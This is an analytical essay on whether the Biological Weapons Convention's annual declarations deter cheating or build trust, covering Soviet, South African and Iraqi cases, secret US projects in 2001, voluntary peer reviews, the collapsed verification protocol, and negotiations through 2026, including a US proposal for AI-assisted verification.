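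In all these cases, outside information exposed the gaps in the returns. The State Department knows what China's returns omit because it has other sources on Chinese research and on two old production sites. The most important discoveries in the Soviet and South African cases came from an accident, two defectors and a drugs arrest. A return may still have helped someone confirm a suspicion, as when American officials noticed that Moscow had left anthrax out of its entry for Sverdlovsk. That could raise the chance of exposure by a percentage point or two, which would sway only a government already close to deciding against cheating.

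Such cases are limited evidence, because successful deterrence leaves almost no trace. If a defence minister once dropped a plan for a weapons laboratory because it would have to appear on Form A, the only record might be a memo in a closed archive. The known cheats are by definition the governments that the returns did not deter. Their cases can still show how officials thought about the returns. South African officials seem to have treated theirs as a document to word carefully, and there is no sign that they feared it.

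### Why so few states have these weapons

Defenders of the Convention can point out that, even on the American list, only two of about 187 parties have offensive programmes half a century after the treaty came into force, though many more countries have the scientists and equipment to try. The true number of programmes may be higher, since outsiders badly underestimated the Soviet programme and knew little about the South African one until after it had closed. Even so, biological weapons are rare, and the Convention is only one of several possible reasons.

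One rival explanation is that most armies have little use for biological weapons. A living weapon is hard to control and may infect the side that uses it. According to NTI, the Soviet military shared this worry about battlefield use, and planned to use biological weapons against cities and military targets far behind the front. Few countries prepare for that kind of war, and those that do may prefer nuclear weapons. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the Convention existed, so the treaty can't have been the cause. However, the Soviet programme at its height spent between 100 and 200 million roubles a year, so at least one major military thought the weapons were worth a great deal. Low value in battle would not have discouraged South Africa, which wanted to poison individual opponents, or the Soviet institutes that reportedly developed agents for KGB assassinations.

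Moral aversion is another possible explanation. It is older than the Convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germs in war, although the Soviet Union read this as a ban only on using them first. No government today claims a right to biological weapons. Governments that had them lied about it, and South African officials insisted that any offensive use was against official policy. Leaders who were ashamed would say these things, but so would leaders who only feared punishment. Aversion also did not stop thousands of Soviet scientists from working on these weapons, though their managers told many of them that the work was defensive.

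Aversion and the treaty are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. A ban turns distaste into a rule that an official can cite when arguing with a general. It also makes the weapon less useful, since a government can't openly threaten its enemies with something it denies having. In the earlier example, where L was three times G, halving the gain would lower the threshold from 25% to 14%. The Convention may therefore deter some governments by forcing them to keep the weapon secret, even if it doesn't make exposure more likely. The Soviet Union was evidently willing to accept that loss of value, but a country with less money and less interest in biological warfare might not be.

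On this evidence, low military value and aversion probably explain why most governments never seriously considered biological weapons. The Convention may have dissuaded some that were tempted. The effect of the returns is much harder to find, partly because these weapons were already rare when the exchange of returns began. China comes closest to being an example of the returns deterring cheating. The State Department believes that China's old programme lasted until at least the late 1980s, and China filed its first return in 1989. But the programme may have continued for longer, and China had already belonged to the Convention for five years when it filed. If the American assessment is right, China was in violation for much of that time, and it has not acknowledged this in any return since.

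## Whether the returns built trust

Returns that deter nobody could still be worth filing if they help governments trust each other, which is closer to what the parties wanted in 1986. But delegates use "trust" and "confidence" to mean several things. A government may stop worrying about a neighbour's new laboratory once it learns what the laboratory is for. A government that suspects another of cheating may be persuaded by good evidence that the other is complying. Or the officials who handle the Convention may get to know each other and find it easier to ask awkward questions. Returns could bring about any one of these without the others.

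### What would show it

If returns prevent misunderstandings between honest states, some governments should have become uneasy about a foreign laboratory, read that country's return and let the matter drop. Public accounts contain very little evidence of this, perhaps because governments don't announce that they have stopped worrying. The closest evidence is the private queries that a few delegations described to the Johns Hopkins interviewers.

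Earlier opinions were harsher. The *BioWeapons Report 2004*, from BWPP, a network of non-governmental organisations that monitors the Convention, draws on interviews in 2000 and 2001 with delegates from every regional group. Almost all of them said the returns were of little value, though none wanted to give them up. Iran had complained in 1994 that the measures "had not helped significantly to clarify matters". Low participation must explain part of this, since no year up to 2003 brought more than the 53 returns filed in 1996. The Johns Hopkins interviewees were more positive two decades later, but they were different people, mostly from states that file regularly, so opinion may have changed less than the two sets of interviews suggest.

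Warranted trust in a suspected state is much harder to produce. It requires evidence that would probably have looked different if the state had cheated. The clearest example would be a government that suspected another, read its return and had good reason to change its mind. But in the best-known cases, American and British officials compared the Soviet and South African returns with what they knew from other sources, and were right to distrust them. Some delegates interviewed in 2000 and 2001 took a return as a sign that a state cared about the Convention. That is a reasonable guess about most states that file returns, but it would have been badly wrong about the Soviet Union.

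Working relations are the easiest to document, because meetings have dates and attendance lists. In November 2022, Philippine officials spent two days training their counterparts in Laos to prepare returns, according to EU CBRN Risk Mitigation, a European Union network on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Laos promised to file by the following April. According to CBW Events, a delegate from Belarus told the August 2025 session that a course on returns had been of high quality and free of politics. Such contacts could help a government that needs to explain an outbreak quickly. They are little evidence of compliance, since the officials involved may not know about a secret laboratory in their own country.

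### The case for the returns

Supporters of the exchange argue that filing changes governments by putting ministries in touch with each other and exposing gaps in national law. The evidence for this is decent, because delegations told the Johns Hopkins team they had experienced such benefits. But these are self-assessments, and nobody has compared countries that file with similar countries that don't.

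Supporters also say that returns give other governments a baseline for questions. This use is documented in the Soviet and South African cases, although in both the questioner already had other information. By 1998, according to BWPP, 18 states had declared biodefence programmes, with staffs ranging from six people to 3,325, and five (Britain, Canada, France, Russia and the United States) had declared past offensive programmes. This information was useful, but Iraq and South Africa had declared only past defensive work, and both had run offensive programmes. A reader who relied on the returns alone would have had a false baseline for those two countries.

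The claim that annual filing creates a habit of openness is mostly unsupported. By BWPP's count, only eight states filed every year from 1987 to 2003: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain and the United States. Filing every year evidently didn't accustom Russia or the United States to disclosing what they most wanted to keep secret. Russia's returns gave an incomplete account of the Soviet weapons programme, and in 2001 the press revealed secret American biodefence projects that the US returns had apparently not mentioned.

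### The American projects of 2001

*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) outlines three secret American projects that the New York Times revealed on 4 September 2001. The Defense Department had built a small production plant, reportedly to see how easily others could build one and whether such a plant could be detected. The department said the plant had made only harmless substitutes for real agents. It also planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, and to test the American vaccine against it. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without a fuse or other parts needed to make it usable.

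The US government said all of this was defensive and legal. Victoria Clarke, the Defense Department's spokesperson, cited consultations between agencies, legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Her assurances were about procedure, and every reviewer she listed was American. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". The bomb was probably the hardest project to defend, because Article I allows agents for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons.

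Whether the projects were legal is a separate question from whether the United States reported them in its returns. In The American Prospect's *Sidebar to “The Invisible Enemy”*, Raymond Zilinskas, the historian of the Soviet programme, said that the Convention permits such research if a state does it openly and reports it in its returns, and that the United States had done neither. BWPP also lists the projects among the work that the United States failed to report. Both accounts are second-hand, and outsiders could not easily check them because the American returns were not public at the time. BWPP also says the United States had already made the anthrax strain, whereas Clarke said in September 2001 that the work had not begun. If she was right, there was nothing yet to report about the strain, so the omission is clearer for the plant and the bomb.

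Officials could perhaps have defended even those omissions on the wording of the forms, because a small plant or an intelligence project might not meet Form A's loose test for which facilities need their own sheet. But a fair summary of the national programme would probably have included both.

Foreign governments said little in public. But one European official told Brugger that many Europeans were concerned because the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The official added that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, American allies said privately that they would have protested openly if the attacks of 11 September had not turned their anger into sympathy. The remarks are anonymous, but two separate publications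 report similar reactions.

Some invented numbers illustrate the European official's worry. Suppose that 5% of states cheat, and that 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest states omit some biodefence work from their returns. Discovering such an omission would raise the chance that a state is cheating from 5% to about 30%. If 40% of honest states omitted such work, the chance would rise only to about 10%. An honest government that leaves out secret defensive work therefore invites suspicion if the work leaks, and it also makes omissions by real cheats look more innocent.

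Governments hostile to Washington were less discreet. At the Review Conference that November, the United States accused six countries, including Iran, of having biological weapons programmes. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) records that Iran replied by accusing the Americans of duplicity, citing the secret projects and American support for Israel. Iran would no doubt have rejected the charge anyway, but the omission gave it a fact to use in its reply. James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the Convention was negotiated, thought that arguable violations seldom matter much unless somebody has other reasons to raise them, and Iran had plenty.

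The projects also complicated the American position on inspections. In July 2001 the United States had rejected the draft protocol, arguing in part that full declarations about biodefence would expose national secrets, while any exclusions would let cheats hide violations. Its own returns already had such exclusions. Zanders and colleagues think the United States also rejected the protocol because it was unwilling to open the projects to outsiders. Clarke denied any connection, though she came close to conceding one by saying that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense".

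A short description on Form A might have spared the United States some of this. Other governments could still have questioned whether the model bomb was lawful, and some would have believed the worst. But they would have been arguing about work the United States had disclosed, instead of wondering what else it had left out. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an American biologist who followed the protocol negotiations, did not believe that her government wanted biological weapons, but she told The American Prospect that the secrecy "makes it look like we're trying to get away with something".

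### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The American projects were on American soil, but the laboratories that Russia complained about in 2022 belonged to Ukraine and received support from the US Defense Department. Ukraine and the United States said that the laboratories did peaceful public-health work, such as tracking dangerous diseases.

Russia used both of the Convention's procedures for complaints. It first called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, held in Geneva that September. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions, but the meeting ended without consensus on whether the answers were good enough. Consensus was never likely, because it required Russia and the countries it had accused to agree.

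Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before, and proposed that the Council's members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only China voted with Russia. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained, which left the resolution seven votes short of the nine it needed. The abstentions are hard to interpret, because some governments may have found the evidence weak while others may just have wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

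The returns could do little for either side. On Form A, a state declares biodefence programmes on its own territory or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. A Ukrainian public-health laboratory with an American grant is arguably neither under American control nor part of a Ukrainian biodefence programme, so both governments could leave it out of that part of the form in good faith. Russia could as easily treat the omission as concealment. A full entry would have established where the laboratories were and who paid for them, but the dispute was about the purpose of the work, and on that the entry would have given only the accused governments' own unverified account.

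Russia has since proposed changing the forms so that states report military biomedical work they carry out in other countries, as CBW Events notes. In August 2026 its delegates were still pressing the other parties to consider the idea. The proposal has some merit, because a laboratory with a foreign military sponsor alarms neighbours when they learn of it from the news. But Russia would give up little, since the Russian sites that worry Western governments most are military institutes inside Russia, which a form on overseas work would not cover. A state running a secret weapons laboratory abroad would presumably leave it off the new form as well.

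### Peer review and laboratory visits

Because a written return proves so little, some governments have invited foreigners to look for themselves. In 2011 France suggested that parties to the Convention review one another's compliance measures, much as members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, review one another's efforts against money laundering. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) covers the six peer reviews that followed.

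| Host | What the visitors examined | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | Biosafety, export controls and training, with visits to two laboratories | More confidence between the parties, though some visitors preferred formal verification |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, 2015 | Forms A and E of each other's returns, then five facilities | Adequate biosafety, and useful comments on the returns |
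| Germany, 2016 | A military microbiology institute | Work consistent with Article I |
| Morocco, 2017 | Biosafety rules, with visits to five institutions | Good transparency, but gaps in law and coordination |
| Georgia, 2018 | A public-health research centre | Nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2022 | A draft biosafety law and the duties of each ministry | Advice on the law, and a clearer idea of what help the country needed |

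Espona (2024) counts 43 states that took part in at least one of these visits. The United States attended five. Other kinds of voluntary visit have also taken place, and BWPP cites a 2021 count of 15 states that had hosted at least one such activity.

The review by the three Benelux countries came closest to checking returns. Experts from each country, many of whom had helped to write their own country's return, read the others' forms, met to resolve unclear points, and then visited declared laboratories to compare the entries with what was there. They said afterwards that the comments had made the returns more relevant and easier to use. This is good evidence that peer review can improve a return, but the exercise could hardly test whether peer review can overcome suspicion, because these three neighbours had very little suspicion of each other to begin with.

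Germany opened a more sensitive site, an army laboratory in Munich that it had declared on Form A. Four biologists and six observers toured it, while ten other participants monitored the exercise. The visitors could examine rooms and equipment, interview staff, and ask to see documents or have photographs taken. They concluded that the work was consistent with the ban. Georgia gave 19 foreign experts similar access to its Lugar Center in Tbilisi, and their hosts escorted them throughout. Four of the experts went into the high-containment laboratory.

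Such findings are stronger evidence than a return, since a laboratory that made weapons would have had to hide the work from trained visitors in the room. But they cover only one building over two or three days. Suppose a state has ten relevant laboratories and does forbidden work in one. Visitors who pick a laboratory at random have a 10% chance of choosing that one, but the chance is close to zero if the host picks, as it did in all these reviews. The Western experts who visited Soviet and Russian sites in the 1990s faced the same difficulty, even though they had good information about where to look.

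Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from papers that the host governments submitted. Visiting experts tend to be polite, and the Benelux experts' written assessments are not public. The Moroccan review still found faults. The visitors recommended that Morocco draw up a list of dangerous materials and create a body to coordinate its ministries, and a year later Moroccan and American officials held a seminar to plan how to carry out the recommendations. Espona could not establish how often hosts fill such gaps, and thinks future reviews should include a way to measure this. The Kyrgyz review is better evidence for working relations than for compliance. It helped officials work out which ministry was responsible for what, but a planned visit to a city laboratory did not take place, according to UNIDIR.

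### The objections to voluntary visits

Russia did not accept that the visits were informative. In a diplomatic note, it wrote that one of the reviews created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". Espona does not name the review, but the note is dated 10 October 2018, five weeks before the visit to the Lugar Center in Tbilisi. If the note concerned that visit, as seems likely, Russia had dismissed the exercise before it took place. The Lugar Center also had American funding, like the Ukrainian laboratories that Russia complained about four years later. The visit may have reassured the 17 countries that sent experts, but there is no sign that it reassured Russia, the most suspicious government.

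Russia's objection has some merit, however. Cuba has also questioned whether purely voluntary reviews can assess how well a state carries out the Convention. One government told the Johns Hopkins interviewers that the assurance is largely illusory, because the host controls access to places, people and information. That is a fair description of all six reviews. Espona suggests that groups of states agree on standard templates, which would set in advance what a host must show and bring in observers from every region. A host could still decline to invite anyone, but it would have less freedom to arrange a flattering visit.

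Some governments also object that voluntary measures draw effort away from a binding verification system. China has said that such initiatives should contribute to a verification protocol "rather than hinder" it, although Chinese experts took part in the French and Moroccan reviews. Supporters reply that visits let governments test methods a verification system would need.

The history gives the objection little support. Negotiations on the protocol collapsed ten years before France proposed peer review, so peer review can't have caused the collapse. The European Union had wanted the protocol, and five of its members organised the first three reviews. Some of the experts who went to Paris in 2013 still preferred formal verification afterwards, which suggests that taking part in a review does not make people content with less.

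The objection is stronger when it is about delegates' time. Many delegations at the Geneva talks consist of one person, and CBW Events reports that in August 2026 some of the smaller ones could not follow all the groups working in parallel. If they spend an afternoon on peer review, they can't spend it on verification. Russia's form for overseas laboratories is now another demand on their time. On the last day of the August session, the parties provisionally agreed on a paragraph meant to balance proposals for changing the returns with proposals for voluntary measures, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to read it.

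## False comfort and the dispute over weak verification

Some critics go further than Russia and China and say that unverified declarations do harm. A worried government watches its neighbours, stocks vaccines and pays analysts to look for secret laboratories, but it may stop if declarations reassure it. If those declarations are false, the exchange has helped the country that lied and left others less safe than they would have been without it.

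The charge of false comfort depends on four claims: that somebody believed a false declaration, that they believed it more firmly than the evidence justified, that they took fewer precautions as a result, and that the lack of those precautions caused harm or at least left people at greater risk.

### Did the returns comfort anyone?

Low readership counts against the first claim. Most of the officials who prepare returns seldom look at those from other countries, and a return can't directly mislead a government that hasn't read it. The best-documented readers were American and British officials, who distrusted what the Soviet Union and South Africa had filed.

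A minister could still feel reassured without reading the declarations, for example after hearing that a record number of states had filed them. But there is no good example of a government that became less vigilant for this reason.

The second claim has a little more support. Japan's delegate told the August 2025 session that the measures provide evidence of compliance, which is well beyond what an unchecked form can show. But a speech urging others to file is poor evidence of what Japan's defence planners believe. In South Africa's case, other governments were confident for reasons that had little to do with its return.

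A government that trusts a declaration too much may still make the same decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 5% chance that its neighbour has a secret weapons programme, which would on average cause it $1 billion in damage. A $40 million vaccine stockpile would prevent that damage. The expected loss without the stockpile is $50 million, so the government buys it. The neighbour then files a return declaring no programme, but a cheat would have filed the same return, so the true chance is still 5%. If officials wrongly lower their estimate to 4.5%, they still buy the vaccine and their mistake does no harm. If they lower it to 3%, they cancel the order, saving $40 million but taking on an expected loss of $50 million. False comfort does damage only when it lowers an estimate past the point where the decision changes, which here is 4%.

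No public case shows a reassuring return leading a government to cut biodefence. Even if a cut followed such a return, it would be hard to attribute to the return, because governments also cut biodefence when money is short or when they consider other threats more urgent.

### Comfort from the treaty itself

The treaty itself is more likely than the declarations to have given false comfort. It came into force 12 years before states submitted the first declarations, and Western governments paid little attention to biological weapons in that period. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was meagre throughout the 1970s. In April 1979, the same month that anthrax escaped from the Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk, Britain handed its military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down to the civilian health service and kept only a small defensive team.

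Britain was cutting its defence budget anyway, and many officers doubted that biological weapons were much use in war. But a ban that both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined probably made the decision easier to defend. If Western governments drew any confidence from the ban, they had no inspections to support it.

The returns can't have caused this neglect, because they did not exist yet. When the first ones arrived in 1987, the United States had been publicly accusing the Soviet Union of cheating for several years. The Review Conference that expanded the forms in 1991 also ordered a study of how to verify the treaty, so the parties evidently didn't think the returns were enough. This counts against the possible objection that the returns prolonged the complacency by letting governments feel they had dealt with verification.

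It is also hard to show that the treaty caused harm. The people who died in Sverdlovsk lived near a Soviet laboratory, and better-prepared Western armies could not have saved them. But if a major war had broken out in the 1980s, Western troops might have faced weapons that their governments had badly underestimated. On this evidence, the treaty probably encouraged some false comfort, and the returns added very little to it.

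### Can weak verification be worse than none?

The charge of false comfort is more serious when someone checks the declarations. A clean inspection reassures people far more than a form does, even if the inspectors had little chance of finding anything. Some opponents of inspections therefore argue that weak verification, meaning checks with a real but low chance of exposing a violation, is worse than none.

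Suppose that 5 of 100 states cheat, and that inspectors catch one cheat in five and never accuse an honest state. The chance that a state that passes is cheating is then about 4%. Ministers who assume that inspectors catch nine cheats in ten would put it at about 0.5%, and the gap between the two figures is false comfort. But the inspectors have also exposed one cheat that would otherwise have gone undetected, and may have deterred another state that was close to cheating. Weak verification is worse than none only if false comfort about the four undetected cheats does more damage than exposure and deterrence prevent.

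A minister who knows that inspectors catch only one cheat in five has little reason to relax. Governments could estimate the detection rate through trials in which one team hides evidence of a mock programme and another looks for it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a text from the current negotiations, encourages voluntary trials of verification measures in cooperation with industry.

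Weak inspections can also do harm without giving anyone false comfort. They cost money, they may expose commercial or military secrets, and a cheat may learn from them what inspectors look for. These harms mattered more than false comfort in the American decision of 2001 to reject the draft verification protocol.

### From VEREX to a draft protocol

The 1991 conference ordered a study that became known as VEREX, short for "verification experts". Government scientists met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, inspections, interviews and sampling. They found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could raise confidence in compliance. Their task was technical, so they did not have to decide which measures governments would accept.

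A special conference in September 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2024) quote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, was to find measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible", and to include verification measures only "as appropriate". The aims of reliability and minimal intrusion conflicted, because inspectors who see less are less likely to find a violation.

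By early 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned years of disputed drafts into a compromise text. The text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have sent staff on short visits to declared sites chosen at random. If one party suspected another of a violation, it could have asked the organisation to investigate.

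Choosing sites at random would have been an improvement on later voluntary visits, where the host picks the laboratory. The usual argument for combining these measures is that each makes cheating harder in a different place. A cheat would be reluctant to use a declared vaccine plant that visitors might enter. A secret site would cost more, have no innocent explanation if found, and still be open to investigation.

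### The American rejection

In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the draft protocol. He said the traditional approach to arms control did not suit biological weapons. The protocol, he said, "will not enhance our confidence in compliance and will do little to deter" states that wanted such weapons, and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

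Mahley had a point about detection. Visitors who spent a day or two at a declared laboratory would have had little chance of recognising weapons work that the host had carefully disguised. The complaint about business secrets is harder to weigh. A company could lose a valuable process if an inspector leaked it. Negotiators could reduce that risk by limiting what visitors see, but the visits would then be less informative.

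The protocol's best-organised defenders worked at the University of Bradford. Graham Pearson, who had attended VEREX as a British expert, led the Bradford project. It produced 33 briefing papers for negotiators between 1997 and February 2001, and another series that evaluated the protocol's text. Shortly before the American announcement, he and his colleagues compared the Convention with and without the protocol. They concluded that the protocol would bring significant benefits and that confidence in compliance would grow over time.

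A government deciding whether to accept the draft protocol was right to compare it with returns that nobody checks. The protocol could be a poor way to catch cheats and still be better than those returns. Mahley's statement about confidence and deterrence implies that it would have been almost no improvement, but the power to investigate suspicious sites was surely worth something.

The Bradford group also wrote that the protocol was meant to increase transparency and give governments more and better information about relevant facilities, and that the aim had never been a "verification" protocol. That answers the complaint that the protocol could not verify compliance, but it also concedes that the complaint was true. There was therefore some danger that the public would mistake the protocol for verification and feel safer than it should.

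Another criticism was that the negotiators had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Bradford papers replied that the biological protocol had the same basic structure, but that its details suited biology and its declarations built on the existing returns. Jonathan Tucker, who compared the two arrangements, also thought the protocol should combine declarations with on-site inspections. He wanted rewards for states that complied and penalties for those that broke the rules or did not join.

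In an August 2001 paper, the group called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Dando co-wrote the paper, so he is not a neutral judge when he and Whitby now write that two decades have been wasted. Their most useful evidence comes from Mahley himself, who wrote in 2010 that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. Agencies had done enough work to show why other countries' proposals would fail, he wrote, but nobody had tried to develop alternatives that might succeed.

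Mahley had no obvious reason to invent this, since it reflects badly on the government he represented. His account weakens any claim that the United States had studied the problem thoroughly and found it insoluble, though it doesn't prove that a better protocol was available.

Because the group worked by consensus, the refusal ended the negotiations. CBW Events notes that some delegates had wanted to continue without the United States. They might have produced a treaty, but it would not have covered the country with the largest biodefence programme.

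### Iraq's declarations to UN inspectors

While the diplomats were negotiating, UN inspectors were checking declarations by Iraq, which was actually cheating. Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms required it to declare its biological, chemical and missile programmes and let inspectors supervise their elimination. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the inspections.

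Iraq told the UN in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons. When the first biological weapons inspectors arrived that August, officials admitted to some military research but called it defensive. They said that Al Hakam, which had been the weapons programme's main production site, was an animal feed factory. Inspectors visited the plant that year and again later, but for almost four years they could not prove what it had been used for.

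The best lead came from trade records. With help from supplier countries, UNSCOM learned that in the late 1980s Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow microbes. Iraq said the media were for hospital laboratories, but its hospitals used well under a tonne a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraqi officials said that rioters had destroyed much of the missing material after the war. In April 1995 UNSCOM warned the Security Council of a high risk that Iraq had used the media to make weapons.

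This discrepancy was strong evidence because few honest countries would have had one like it. If half of cheating countries but only one in a hundred honest ones would show such a discrepancy, the likelihood ratio is 50, and finding one raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 72%. Iraq also couldn't alter the evidence, since the suppliers had their own records of the sales.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm.

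Iraq made its first admission five weeks before Kamel defected, although people sometimes credit him with exposing the whole programme. UNSCOM's questions had helped to force that admission, as had sanctions on Iraqi oil, which the Council would not lift until the inspectors were satisfied. Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons only after Kamel defected, so the inspectors probably would not have obtained that admission so soon without him.

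UNSCOM had powers that no body under the Convention has had. Its inspectors could choose sites and arrive without warning. They could take samples, copy documents, question staff and install cameras. They had their own helicopters, could use an American spy plane, and received intelligence from governments. By contrast, the Convention's Implementation Support Unit may not even comment on what a return contains. The 2001 protocol would have provided inspectors, but with much less freedom than UNSCOM's.

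Even so, UNSCOM missed a great deal. It took four years to get an admission from Iraq about a plant UNSCOM staff had already visited, and the plant kept its equipment until inspectors supervised the plant's destruction in 1996. UNSCOM also struggled to confirm Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, because Iraq had few records to prove it. When the inspectors left in December 1998, UNSCOM still considered Iraq's biological declaration incomplete. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. Many governments had not believed Iraq's claim because it had lied so often.

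An opponent of the protocol can fairly argue from this that brief visits to declared sites would have caught very little. But if Iraq had only been required to submit a declaration, its April 1991 denial might have stood. The growth media mattered because somebody had the authority to demand an explanation and reject a bad one.

Iraq is also evidence that imperfect inspections don't necessarily make governments complacent. By 1995 some members of the Security Council wanted to ease the sanctions, and the unanswered questions about Iraq's biological weapons program made that harder. UNSCOM reported what it could not account for as well as what it had checked. An inspectorate that only announced how many sites had passed could easily have encouraged complacency.

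### The working group since 2022

The protocol's failure kept verification out of serious negotiation under the Convention for about twenty years. The American position began to soften when Sullivan (2021), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, asked delegations to give up "all-or-nothing mindsets" about strengthening the treaty. At the Review Conference the following year, the United States said it was willing to explore possible verification measures.

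That conference set up a working group open to all parties and gave it 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. The group had seven subjects, including verification, and must make decisions by consensus. The parties also stated that the new group did not replace the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, so the old negotiation has never formally ended.

The parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. When the December session closed, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events. Iran had repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation supported it.

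Progress since then has been faster. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed about 75% of the draft by the end of the February session, including text accepted only informally. On the second day of the August session, the chair announced that delegates had formally agreed 90.6%. By the end of that month, the agreed share was 93.5%, again including informally agreed text.

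These percentages make the talks look closer to success than they are. The chair had set aside several of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and whether future bodies would need consensus to act. All agreement is also provisional, and any party may withdraw its agreement if the whole document fails. CBW Events reports that on the first day of the August meeting, some delegations refused to confirm passages already agreed in informal talks. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions, and a week before the meeting their ministers promised to cooperate more closely on the Convention.

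The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious choice. The Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of alleged attacks but would be a poor basis for checking whether a country is secretly making such weapons.

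### What an agreement would and wouldn't settle

An agreement in December would not itself start inspections. Delegates broadly accept that the 2027 Review Conference should create another open-ended group, this one to develop measures on compliance and verification. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would normally report to the following Review Conference, due in 2032. It would consider mandatory declarations, on-site inspections, investigations of suspected violations and perhaps a new agency. The BWC Working Group draft does guard against one form of false comfort by stating that returns "can complement but should not substitute for verification".

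The parties still disagree about whether verification must be legally binding. The 2022 mandate left the question open with the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". When the chair reused the phrase in February, some delegates objected that no effective verification system has ever rested on voluntary commitments. Others accepted that a system needs a binding core but thought voluntary measures could reinforce it. In August the United States again questioned the wording.

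A legal duty to admit inspectors can make a refusal more informative, though it doesn't make a state's declarations true. A state that declines a voluntary visit may simply be busy or object to the visitors. If it turns away inspectors whom a treaty requires it to admit, other governments have much better grounds for suspicion. Preferring voluntary measures is also reasonable, because they can begin at once, while binding rules can take decades to negotiate. A core of binding rules with voluntary additions would have both advantages, but Russia, Iran and the United States would all have to accept it.

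States also disagree about what to verify. In February the United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. Some wanted to include Article X, on cooperation in peaceful biology, and others pointed out that articles beyond the first two also contain prohibitions. The narrower scope would suit inspectors better, because they can look for a weapons programme, but whether a rich country has shared enough technology is largely a political question.

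A smaller argument in August raised a problem much like the Convention's basic one. The parties plan to take advice from independent scientists, who would declare any conflicts of interest. Some delegates asked what would happen if a scientist left something out, and worried that the declarations would be ineffective without penalties. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has made such declarations himself, replied in his account that experts take them seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation and lose them future work. That is a fair argument about scientists whose colleagues know them well, but it is less persuasive about governments, since South Africa kept an inaccurate return on file for years with almost no damage to its reputation.

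### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised many diplomats after 24 years of American reluctance. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

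Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the speech matters mainly as a political opening. He reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but that none expects it to solve the problem alone. Some increasingly believe that real verification is impossible, because legitimate and hostile research use the same equipment. He suggests that the parties use American interest to get other kinds of help, such as AI tools that would let poorer countries prepare their returns.

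Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, was much less hopeful. In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published on his blog, The Trench, he points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no policy paper followed. The United States also submitted no working paper to the December negotiations. It held a lunchtime event, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

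Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at the event. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) treats the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states gather information and fill in their returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also said AI might eventually support verification, but he did not mention it when he discussed verification at the end of his speech.

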